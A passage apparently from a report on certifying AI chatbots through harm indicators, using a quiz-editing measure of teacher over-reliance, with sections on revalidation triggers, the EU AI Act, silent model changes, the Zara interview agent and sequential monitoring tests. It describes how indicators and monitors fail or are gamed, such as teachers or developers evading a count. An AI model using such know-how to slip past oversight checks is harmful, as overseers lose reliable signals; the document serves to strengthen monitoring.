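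Few edits can mean good drafts in one setting and inattentive users in another. A doctor who knows that a wrong prescription could kill someone may check every suggestion and change only the bad ones, while a tired teacher may hand out a revision quiz without reading it. If a certifier used the quiz indicator in a clinic, it would flag careful doctors whenever the suggestions were good. Intelehealth's signal would improve if its doctors stopped checking. In either setting, someone has to judge the drafts independently to find out why there are few edits.

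Local circumstances can also make an indicator misleading. An indicator for missed crises might count replies to distressed users that mention no source of help. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The indicator would not count the chatbot's reply as a missed crisis, because it mentioned therapy. That might well be correct where therapy is free, but where many users can't pay for it, the indicator will miss cases like hers.

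### Have people changed, or have different people arrived?

When a count moves while the model and the setting stay the same, the cause may be a change in who is using the model, which a certifier could mistake for a change in users' habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), the largest study of this question, suggests this explanation. It followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. It left out anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so most of these users were probably new. It also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day to track how overall use was changing.

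Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that overall use of Copilot changed mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier adopters. Simple factual queries fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users barely changed, even though the overall shift looks as if people had learned to hand more of their writing to the chatbot. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10% over the time they used Copilot, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. The corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users also differed from light users from the start.

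If this holds for certified systems, a rising count often means that new people have arrived. A few new users may be enough to raise it. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, five conversations contained 61% of the user turns that showed signs of emotional over-reliance. If the people in those conversations had chosen another app, the number of such turns would have fallen by more than half, even if the chatbot and everyone's habits had stayed the same.

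Hicke and Tomlinson studied only six months of one product. They looked at broad features such as the type of task, which a language model labelled, and didn't measure harm. The type of task can stay the same from week to week while a teacher reads the answers less and less carefully. An average over thousands of people can also hide a few whose use grows quickly, and those may be the ones who come to harm. One teenager quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues in the 2025 study used Character.AI only now and then at first, but every day after becoming depressed.

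Outside events can also change nearly everyone's habits at once. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Impermanence* that when the pandemic abruptly changed how customers of the grocery delivery service Instacart shopped in March 2020, the accuracy of a model the company used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61%. They say the company seems to have noticed too late. This case is only an analogy for an indicator of harm, because what failed was a system's predictions. Instacart could at least compare those predictions with what then happened, which a certifier who has only the count cannot do.

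### How new habits can alter the count

*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways people adapt to AI products. The paper grew out of a meeting of researchers and practitioners from universities and technology companies. It is about experiments that test whether a product works, but each of these adaptations could also affect an indicator of harm. They are given as examples, and the paper does not measure how often they occur.

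Some users learn to write better prompts. A teacher might learn to specify the learning outcomes, last week's common mistakes and the number of questions. The draft then needs no correction, so the indicator wrongly flags the teacher, as it does when a new version of the model writes better drafts. If 32 of the 144 careful teachers whom the indicator did not previously flag work like this, the chatbot loses its certificate because its users have become more skilful.

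Looking at the requests as well wouldn't solve this for the certifier, because short requests are an ambiguous sign of over-reliance too. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of prompts that spelled out the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points, as more people left it for the system to infer. They suggest that users now expect the system to understand more from less explicit prompts. If so, a teacher who types three words may have stopped thinking, or may just know that three words are enough. The two samples came from different conversations, and ChatGPT itself changed in those years, so the comparison can't show how much any one person learned.

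**Moving to new tasks.** Chou and colleagues give the example of a two-week experiment that covers routine debugging with a coding assistant, after which people start using the assistant to move whole codebases to a new system. If the experiment included a task, analysts can correct for people later doing it more often. Suppose that 100 of the original 200 teachers used the chatbot only for quizzes, with 5 classrooms harmed, and the other 100 also used it for lesson plans, with 35 harmed. If three-quarters of teachers later use it for lesson plans, the certifier can expect 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 35% = 27.5% of classrooms to be harmed, as long as the risk within each group stays the same.

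This correction isn't possible for a task that nobody observed. If teachers begin to let the chatbot mark essays, the fieldwork provides no rate of harm for essay marking to put into the sum, and visiting more classrooms that use the chatbot only for quizzes won't supply one. The quiz indicator could also stay low, because a teacher might still edit every quiz after they stop reading the essays.

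Some people who have a bad early experience never come back, even if the product later improves. Suppose 40 careful teachers, none of them flagged, notice the chatbot making mistakes and stop using it. The indicator still flags 48 of the remaining 160 classrooms. That is 30%, which is over the 25% limit, even though the number of harmed classrooms is still 40. The formula also overestimates the share harmed, at 29% instead of 25%, because the departures lowered specificity among the remaining classrooms.

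People may also leave because they are doing better. In the 2025 study of teenagers, 18 posts described using Character.AI less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other priorities. As these users leave, those who remain are more likely to be dependent, so the share flagged can rise even while people recover. A certifier who looks only at current users can't tell whether this is happening or the chatbot is making more people dependent.

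**Reacting to monitoring.** Users may also change their behaviour because they know they are being monitored. Suppose a school announces that it will review teachers who hand out unedited quizzes, and half of the 32 harmed teachers the indicator used to flag start changing one word in each quiz. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, as it did when the developer introduced the two-draft screen, but this time the product has not changed. Campbell's warning about indicators used for decisions applies to teachers as much as to the developer, especially if a flag could affect their careers.

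Nobody seems to have measured how users of a certified chatbot respond to being counted, but there are signs that some would hide their use or leave. Eighteen posts in the 2025 study expressed shame about using Character.AI, and one teenager kept quiet about how much they used it for fear of being judged. In the 2026 study, Namvarpour and colleagues report that one user, worried about exposing personal information, left a platform when it asked for a face scan to verify age. The scan was meant to protect minors, but once this user left, no indicator on that platform could count them.

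The same reluctance can affect the original fieldwork. Nguyen and colleagues took their adult conversations from an earlier survey of 303 users, of whom only 167 agreed to donate their chats. If the people most ashamed of their reliance were the most likely to refuse, an indicator based on the donated chats may have missed the heaviest dependence from the start.

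## Writing into the certificate which changes require revalidation

If a certificate states only that "the chatbot" is safe for "teachers", nobody has to recheck the indicator in classrooms when the developer redesigns the screen or a new district signs up. A certifier can prevent this by writing validity conditions, the circumstances under which the certificate's claims hold, into the certificate. For each condition, the certificate should specify what counts as a change, who must report it and who must prove that the indicator still works.

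Documents that govern AI systems rarely specify which changes require revalidation. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) examined 34 of them and found none that stated a date or event after which somebody should check the document again. Zietsman designed the scoring scheme himself, but all five raters agreed on this point. There is also little research on the problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and found only 14 that dealt mainly with how validity holds up over time.

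### Eight conditions and who answers for them

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) suggests using the same five entries to describe both what an evaluator observed and what someone now wants to claim, so that anyone can compare the two entry by entry. The entries are the object evaluated, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. The population has to be a rule for admitting cases that an auditor can apply, such as "teachers in the district's state secondary schools who handed out at least five AI-drafted quizzes last term", rather than a label such as "secondary teachers". Reynolds writes about benchmark scores, so using his entries for an indicator of harm extends his argument.

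For the quiz indicator, the five entries expand into eight conditions:

| Condition | What counts as a change | Who reports it | Who must show that the indicator still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model build | Any new version of the model, even under the same product name | Developer | Developer |
| Prompts | Any edit to the chatbot's standing instructions or to the request templates it offers | Developer, or the school for its own templates | Developer |
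| Tools | Adding, removing or updating a tool, such as a textbook search | Developer | Developer |
| Interface | Any change to what teachers see between request and finished quiz, or to what the log records | Developer | Developer |
| User group | Teachers who fall outside the admission rule | School | Developer, if it wants them covered |
| Setting | A new task, type of school or policy on using AI | School | Developer, if it wants the setting covered |
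| Raters | New assessors, a new scoring guide or a new version of a model used as a judge | Certifier | Certifier |
| Fieldwork | A new definition of the harm, or findings that contradict the original ones | Certifier, though anyone may submit evidence | Certifier |

Whoever can see a change is responsible for reporting it. Reynolds points out that only the developer can identify the exact build, while only the organisation using the system knows who its users are and what they ask for. A school, for example, may change how it uses a product without the developer noticing.

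Whoever wants the certificate to keep covering something that has changed, usually the developer, bears the burden of proof. A school that reports new teachers shouldn't have to pay for classroom visits, or it will stop reporting them. But the developer can't enter classrooms without the school's consent, so the contract has to secure access. When the raters or fieldwork change, the certifier bears the burden instead, because a developer shouldn't lose its certificate when the certifier hires stricter assessors.

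Even recording the model build is difficult. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers scattered evaluation results into one standard record, and applies it to 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. Different sources used the names "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" for what might be the same model. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The cards include an optional field where developers can record whether a newer version has superseded a model. A certificate should make that field compulsory, and should add the users, the setting and the fieldwork to the card's details of the test run.

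### Validity lapses unless someone shows that it continues

When a condition changes, the certificate needs a default. Aviation has a strict one. DO-330 is a standard for qualifying the software tools that engineers rely on when they get aircraft software certified. Zietsman, who draws on a 2013 guide to the standard, describes three cases:

- If the tool, its version, its requirements and its operating environment are all the same as before, it stays qualified.
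- If only the environment has changed, the tool stays qualified provided that the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, and an impact analysis determines which of the earlier evidence still stands.

Regardless of its size, a change matters if it affects the relationship between the tool's output and the aims of certification. If the applicant can't show that this relationship is intact, the qualification lapses.

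Zietsman applies the rule to documents such as a chatbot's standing instructions, and calls the analogy structural. The analogy seems to fit an indicator better. A certifier relies on the quiz count much as an aviation authority relies on the output of a testing tool, so the indicator is the tool, and the chatbot, the teachers and the schools are its environment. A new scoring guide changes the tool, while a new version of the chatbot changes the environment. The two-draft screen from the earlier example also changes the environment. It is a small change to the software, but the developer would have to show that unedited quizzes still accompany lost judgement, which it could not do.

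The analogy is weaker when it comes to proving equivalence. Engineers can run a tool in its new environment and compare the outputs, but they can't find out how teachers will respond to a new screen without trying it with teachers. Chatbots also change often. If every update suspended the whole certificate, it would be suspended much of the time and schools would learn to ignore it.

A strict default also rewards silence, since a developer who reports nothing keeps its certificate. The certifier should therefore treat an unreported change as grounds for withdrawal, whether or not it did any damage. (FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, has its own rules for change notices.)

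Zietsman adds that a document should list its assumptions, because assumptions can fail without any obvious event. His example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches a reference table for every input, but the guarantee still depends on accurate sensors and on other aircraft behaving as the engineers assumed. He considers this part of his proposal less mature than triggers based on dates or events.

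For the quiz indicator, the list might contain three assumptions:

- The log records an edit only when a teacher has changed the text.
- Drafts contain something that a careful teacher would want to change.
- Teachers do their checking on the draft and not in the request.

The two-draft screen breaks the first assumption, a model that writes flawless drafts breaks the second, and teachers who learn to write detailed requests break the third. Someone with this list has a fair chance of recognising a dangerous update before it is released.

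### Which claims have to be tested again

Reynolds argues that an update reopens only the links in an argument whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. This would spare the certifier from repeating everything. The quiz certificate rests on four claims:

- **Log claim:** quizzes that the log calls unedited really went out unedited.
- **Accuracy claim:** the indicator flags 80% of harmed classrooms and leaves 90% of unharmed ones unflagged.
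- **Coverage claim:** the classrooms that fieldworkers visited represent the ones the certificate covers.
- **Pass claim:** the indicator flags no more than 25% of classrooms.

If the developer moves its logs to a new database, only the log claim reopens, and an auditor can settle it by comparing some logged quizzes with the ones pupils received. Adding a district reopens the coverage claim, and the accuracy claim for that district's teachers. The two-draft screen reopens the log claim and the accuracy claim, and the pass claim cannot be settled until both of those are. The certifier does not need a new definition of over-reliance or a new guide for assessing teachers in any of these cases. Reynolds similarly expects evaluators to reuse task definitions, admission rules and scoring procedures, but to collect new evidence about outputs when the build changes materially.

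He warns mainly about combining results that are individually sound. After the two-draft update, the certifier's new count and its old estimate of accuracy are both correct, but they describe different versions of the chatbot, so the formula that combines them gives a wrong figure for the share harmed. The certificate should forbid this calculation until somebody has shown that the old accuracy figures apply to the new version.

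Testing only what has changed also depends on how much detail the fieldworkers kept. If they recorded who types the short requests that bring up the new screen, the certifier knows which classrooms to visit first. If they kept only the overall 80% figure, the certifier has to sample all the classrooms again.

Reynolds illustrates his method with invented results for a law firm's AI research assistant. After lawyers had reviewed its memos, 1 in 200 on termination clauses still had a substantive defect, compared with 18 in 200 on notice periods. With a tolerance of 3%, the evidence supports the first use and defeats the second. It leaves any later build unresolved, because nobody tested one. A certificate could likewise list each claim as supported, defeated or unresolved, instead of being valid or invalid as a whole.

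Reynolds accepts that this flexibility lets an evaluator rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes. After the two-draft update, for example, a developer might ask for a certificate that covers only teachers who write long requests, for whom the indicator still works. The certifier should agree on any such fallback before seeing the results, and tell schools which teachers the narrower certificate leaves out. Nobody has yet tested whether the method helps evaluators catch more failures.

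DO-330 is compatible with Reynolds's argument because it determines who must provide a justification after a change, while his links determine how much that justification must cover. The impact analysis in DO-330 already works in a similar way.

### A stable purpose does not protect the indicator

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) offer another way to decide what carries over between versions in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*. They ran a four-week randomised trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science students in English secondary schools. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the second. Students assigned to Medly scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who revised in their own way. Medly paid for the evaluation, which measured attainment but not harm.

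Harrison and colleagues call such a product a "moving intervention", since the software and the way schools use it both keep changing. Of the six teachers who returned a survey, two set Medly as homework and four used it in lessons. But the researchers don't think every update creates a new product. Models and interfaces change quickly, teaching functions such as feedback change more slowly, and the teaching purpose is the most stable. Evidence from one version may therefore partly apply to the next if the functions and purpose stay the same.

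That reasoning holds for the construct behind the quiz indicator. As long as the chatbot is meant to save teachers time without replacing their judgement, over-reliance is worth measuring, and the certifier needn't repeat the workshops that identified it. But the indicator counts edits, which depend on the layer that changes fastest. The two-draft screen doesn't change the chatbot's purpose or main function, but it halves the indicator's sensitivity. A certificate that exempted "interface-only" updates from revalidation would therefore exempt this one.

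### When the release notes don't reveal the effect

All of this assumes that somebody can tell what an update changes. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, use the term for cases where even expert users can't say why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. The developer may not have recorded the relevant information, users may have no access to it, or it may reach them in a form they can't use in the time they have.

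If the release notes list only "improved quality and bug fixes", the claims lapse under the aviation default because the developer has shown nothing. Reynolds reaches a similar result. If a provider won't let users freeze a build or explain what changed, he recommends a narrower or conditional authorisation, and he accepts that rapid turnover can make some uses impractical. But his approach no longer saves any work, because nobody can tell which links the update left unaffected. The distinction between technology and purpose helps even less, since the notes don't show which layer changed.

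Accurate release notes can also fail to show that a change threatens the indicator. "Short requests now return two drafts to choose from" describes the new screen accurately, but to see the danger, a reader must know that the log counts a choice as an edit and that many of the harmed teachers type short requests. The developer's engineers know how the log works, but only the fieldworkers know about the teachers. The certificate should therefore require someone who knows the fieldwork to check every change notice against the list of assumptions.

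The certificate can also require more informative update notices. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest reporting how performance changed for particular groups, how often the system now gives each kind of output, any new limits or known failures, and the reason for the update. They would compare each version with the one first deployed, so that a series of small updates can't add up unnoticed. For the quiz chatbot, the developer could send the same few hundred requests from teachers to the certified version and the new one, then report differences in the number of drafts, their length, their mistakes and the resulting log entries.

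Average scores alone can't show whether a change requires revalidation. Reynolds cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven. The experiment changed the questions, not the model, but an average could hide the effects of a model update in the same way.

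If the comparison finds no meaningful difference in what teachers see or what the log records, the developer has a good argument that the indicator still works for the same teachers. If it finds differences, it can't show how teachers will react to them, so someone has to visit classrooms. That takes time, so the certificate should require the developer to keep the certified version available until the visits are over. The two weeks' notice OpenAI gave for GPT-4o would hardly be enough to arrange them.

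### Would existing law catch the change?

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system triggers a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, a change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose. It is also substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count.

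The rule might not apply to the quiz chatbot. Education is one of the Act's high-risk areas, but Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. If the chatbot did count as high-risk, its provider would carry out the assessment without an outside body. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Both papers describe the Act as it stood before that amendment, so anyone drafting a certificate should check the amended wording.

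Even where the rule applies, it probably wouldn't cover the two-draft screen. The chatbot still drafts quizzes, and the drafts are just as accurate. An interface change can be substantial if it affects human oversight, but here the same 40 teachers have stopped exercising judgement as before, so oversight is no worse. The update damaged the indicator without affecting the system's compliance. The Act's rule concerns whether a system still meets its requirements, which is a matter for recertification, and wasn't written to protect a certifier's indicators.

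Ferrario and Hatherley's invented example shows that the rule can also miss changes in behaviour. A hospital network upgrades its scanners, and a provider retrains a system that advises doctors on stroke patients. Overall accuracy improves slightly and no substantial modification occurs. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and doctors who had learned when to trust it can no longer rely on what they learned. If a certifier had used doctors' overrides as a sign of careful review, the update could have changed what an override meant.

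The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach to medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan to define in advance which changes they may make and, as Zietsman describes it, which performance specifications would trigger a new submission. Mirto and colleagues report that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its guidance on managing these devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft.

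The FDA doesn't regulate quiz software, but a certifier could borrow the idea. A plan would stop the two-draft screen only if it tested the indicator's accuracy. If the plan instead allowed new screens as long as drafts stayed accurate, the update would go through, and if it used the share of classrooms flagged, the update would look like an improvement. A plan that tests accuracy might, for instance, let the developer change the screen if visits to a sample of classrooms still show a sensitivity of at least 70% and a specificity of at least 85% (both figures are invented). The two-draft screen would fail that test because its sensitivity is 40%.

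### Triggers for the quiz indicator

The certificate can list these rules in a table that developers, schools and auditors all use. This table covers only announced changes, not measured signals or calendar limits.

| Change | Affected claim | Required check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, standing instructions or tool | Accuracy | Send the same requests to both versions; visit classrooms if the drafts differ in ways that could affect editing |
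| New screen between request and finished quiz | Log and accuracy | Compare logged edits with the actual text; visit classrooms that use the new screen |
| New log format only | Log | Compare a sample of logged quizzes with the ones pupils received |
| Teachers outside the admission rule | Coverage and accuracy | Visit classrooms in the new group before the certificate covers it |
| New task, such as marking essays | Coverage | Carry out new fieldwork on that task, and leave it uncovered until then |
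| New school policy on unedited quizzes | Accuracy | Visit both flagged and unflagged classrooms |
| New assessors or scoring guide | Accuracy | Have old and new assessors score the same cases, or apply both guides to them |
| Findings that contradict the original fieldwork | Accuracy, and possibly the choice of indicator | Repeat the disputed part of the fieldwork |
| Update with no usable description | Log, accuracy and pass | Keep the certificate on the old version; treat the claims as lapsed for the new one until the checks are complete |

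## Detecting changes that nobody announced

A certifier that requires revalidation after every announced change can still miss important changes that nobody announces. A vendor may alter a model without renaming it, or teachers may stop reading the quizzes they edit. To catch such changes, the certifier can monitor several signals and decide in advance what result for each one triggers revalidation. If the certifier waits to see the results before setting the rule, a developer who could lose a certificate will find reasons to ignore them.

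### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | Example for the quiz chatbot | Change it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Replies to the same test requests, sent every day | A new or altered model, even under the old name |
| User mix | Teachers' subjects and experience, share of new accounts | New groups arriving or old ones leaving |
| Usage | Requests per teacher, their length, the tasks | New habits and new tasks |
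| Indicator readings | Share of classrooms flagged | A change in harm, in the indicator's accuracy or in the mix of classrooms, but not which of these |
| Complaints | Reports from teachers, pupils and parents | Harm that somebody notices and blames on the chatbot |
| Incidents | A confirmed case of pupils marked down by a wrong answer key | Serious harm, one case at a time |

The first four can stay steady while the indicator fails. At certification, 144 careful teachers were editing their quizzes, and the indicator correctly did not flag them. Suppose 24 of them start changing a few words without reading the rest. The model writes the same drafts, the same teachers send the same number of requests for the same tasks, and the log records about as many edits as before.

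| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Unharmed | 16 | 120 | 136 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

The certifier sees only the bottom row, which is the same as at certification. Sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50%, and the formula still puts the share of harmed classrooms at 20% when it is now 32%. Outputs, user mix, usage and flags describe the chatbot, its users and what they do with it, but they don't record whether a teacher has stopped exercising judgement, so they can't show that the relationship between the sign and the harm has changed. A change in any of them gives the certifier a reason to send fieldworkers, but the indicator may have failed even if none of them changes.

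Complaints and incidents are more direct evidence, because somebody has judged that harm occurred. An incident in a classroom that the indicator didn't flag may be a missed case, which bears directly on sensitivity. One such case proves little, though, since the indicator missed eight harmed classrooms from the start. Complaints are also a poor guide to over-reliance, because a teacher who lets a chatbot do the thinking may be happy with it.

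### Checking the model behind a fixed name

Models sometimes change without an announcement. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak but went undetected for weeks.

An outsider can look for such changes cheaply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers take several samples on each of two occasions and compare the averages. They then repeatedly shuffle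 the samples between the two occasions. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the original one, the model has probably changed.

In tests on small open models, this method picked up changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one model hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers also tracked 189 live endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks, a rate of about two per endpoint per year.

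Many services don't return these probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) therefore use only the tokens themselves. They look for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable, since even a tiny change to the model can change which one is more likely. To find these prompts, they send random prompts three times each at the least random setting and keep those that get more than one answer. They found such prompts easily on most of the 131 endpoints they tried.

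Both methods detect changes regardless of their cause or how little they matter to users, so a provider's switch to different graphics processors could trigger them. Sending fieldworkers into classrooms after every detection would soon exhaust the certifier's money or patience. It makes more sense to ask the developer what happened and then treat the detection like an announced new version, comparing drafts before any classroom visit. The methods would also miss the two-draft screen if the developer added it without changing the model.

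### An interview agent that changed between its deploys

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on how much a product can change without its owner's records showing it. The product is Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. The working paper measures Zara's performance, not whether it harms anyone, so applying the evidence to indicators of harm is an extrapolation.

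Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one a fortnight. Their checklist covered nine areas, including latency, coherence and whether sound and picture stayed in sync. The "stability index" is the average of the nine scores on a standardised scale. Reviewers also rated their overall impression of each interview from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as lost data. Zhang and Esposito compared these scores with the firm's record of code changes, which lists three deploys (releases to the live product) that affected Zara's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July.

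**Reviewers.** Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took about half of each later batch. (A third reviewer scored part of one batch.) B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations below A's. Both scored interviews from the same batches, so a change in Zara over time can't explain the difference. The difference reflects rater severity, which is how strictly a judge scores compared with other judges of the same cases. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in the index, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

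A and B differed by 1.40 standard deviations on latency, where a reviewer has to decide how long a pause is too long. They largely agreed on freezes, which either happen or don't. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A, so it wasn't simply the stricter of the two.

Reviewer B's arrival hid an improvement in the index. The raw index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for the differences between reviewers, it rose by 0.102 a month and by 0.53 over the whole period. The adjustment assumes that neither reviewer got the harder interviews and that the gap between their scores stayed constant. The second assumption was only roughly true, since the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 in individual batches. But A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose slightly faster, by 0.124 a month, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artefact of the adjustment.

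The same thing could happen to any indicator that depends on judgement. When an indicator stays flat, a certifier may conclude that nothing changed, even though a real change was cancelled out by a change of assessor. If the harsher reviewer had left instead, the raw scores would have exaggerated the improvement.

**Movement between deploys.** The largest single shift in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. The last deploy had been seven weeks earlier. Zhang and Esposito estimated that the index typically moved by 0.075 standard deviations in a week. They then let it jump freely at each of the three deploys and estimated the movement that was left over. If the deploys had caused most of the movement, the second figure would have been much smaller than the first, but it was 0.086. They conclude that most of the movement happened between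 logged deploys. (They also use this rate to estimate how long an evaluation stays informative, and arrive at about five weeks.)

That conclusion depends heavily on the late-May shift. When Zhang and Esposito excluded that shift too, the rest of the index was consistent with no movement between deploys. The evidence therefore supports one large unlogged change (a change in measured behaviour that the operator's own records don't explain) rather than constant drift. A certificate whose only triggers were announced changes would still have missed that change.

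The data can't show what caused the change. Someone at the firm may have changed settings or prompts that the code record doesn't cover. The vendor may have updated its model under the same version name. The April deploy may have taken several batches to show its full effect, or both reviewers may have become more lenient at the same time.

Zara may also have stayed the same while the candidates changed. Software and engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Later, referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August. Candidates with better equipment or internet connections could raise the scores for sound and picture without any change to Zara. Zhang and Esposito think a changing pool is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the improvements were largely in areas the engineers had worked on. They can't rule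 it out, since the recordings carry no information about the candidate or the job. A certifier who records the user mix with each reading and checks the model's outputs every day would have a better chance of telling these explanations apart.

**A decline that barely showed in the checklist scores.** The firm also scored interviews in staging, where it tests changes before release, and almost all of these scores came from one reviewer. Zhang and Esposito compared 116 staging interviews from the four weeks before a decline with 78 from its lowest point. The average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9, while the checklist index fell only from 0.02 to −0.11. Coherence fell from 1.00 to 0.87, and every other area stayed at 0.92 or above.

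The engineers were working on reconnection problems in June, which may explain some of the decline. But the decline began three weeks before their first code change for those problems and reached its lowest point the week after they reversed one of the changes. The reviewer may also have become harsher, although impressions of the live product stayed flat over the same weeks. If the decline was real, the reviewer noticed something that wasn't on the checklist.

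A field-derived indicator is even more exposed to this problem because it is a very short checklist, with only one item in the case of the quiz indicator. To guard against it, a certifier could ask a few teachers or observers each term an open question about how things are going with the chatbot, and treat suddenly much less positive answers as a trigger even if the count hasn't changed.

**Complaints.** Starting in May, Zhang and Esposito could also use support tickets. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is consistent with the improvement in the index. They model the number of complaints as the number of sessions, times the share that fail, times the chance that someone who experiences a failure reports it, plus noise. The chance of reporting can change when the users do. For instance, candidates who come through a friend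 at the firm may be less willing to complain than strangers. Zhang and Esposito therefore use the tickets only as evidence of the direction and rough size of the change. For over-reliance, even the direction would be doubtful, because a teacher who stops checking drafts also stops finding mistakes to complain about.

### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

Signals that arrive every day can be tested every day, but each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a certifier tests once a week whether the share of flagged classrooms has risen, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 36-week school year is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. If each test adds new data to the old, the tests share data and the chance grows more slowly, but it still rises well above 5%.

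The same problem can produce false reassurance. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated an auditor who wants to show that an update changes less than 2% of a model's decisions. The auditor recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every five samples and stops as soon as the bound falls below 2%. This procedure passed 33% of updates that changed exactly 2% of decisions, instead of the intended 5%.

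Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the data. One such test is a series of bets. The certifier starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, case by case, against the claim that nothing has changed. The certifier sets the terms so that the stake doesn't grow on average if the claim is true. If an alarm is raised when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however often the certifier checks.

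*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to two versions of a model. Both receive the same prompts, a scoring function rates a chosen behaviour in their replies, and the test bets on the difference between the scores. The auditor sets a tolerance so that trivial differences don't count.

A certifier could run a sequential test on any of the signals, but to detect a changed relation between indicator and harm, the test has to use the indicator's mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a suitable alarm. They designed it for the errors of deployed models, so using it for an indicator is again an extrapolation. The alarm goes off when

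lower bound on average error since deployment > upper bound on error at the start + tolerance

Both bounds allow for chance, and the lower one holds each time the data are checked. For the quiz indicator, an error is a harmed classroom without a flag or an unharmed one with a flag. At certification, there were 8 + 16 = 24 errors in 200 classrooms, or 12%. After the two-draft screen, there were 24 + 16 = 40, or 20%.

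*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a similar alarm and suggests that it may be a reason to take a model offline and retrain it. The equivalent for an indicator is to stop converting its flags into estimates of harm until somebody has revalidated the indicator.

Averaging over the whole period makes this alarm slow. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points, so the average error has to pass 17% before the alarm goes off. If the indicator works as before for four terms and the two-draft screen then arrives, the average doesn't pass 17% until the seventh term with the new screen, even if fieldworkers measure every classroom perfectly. The certifier could restart the average every year, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

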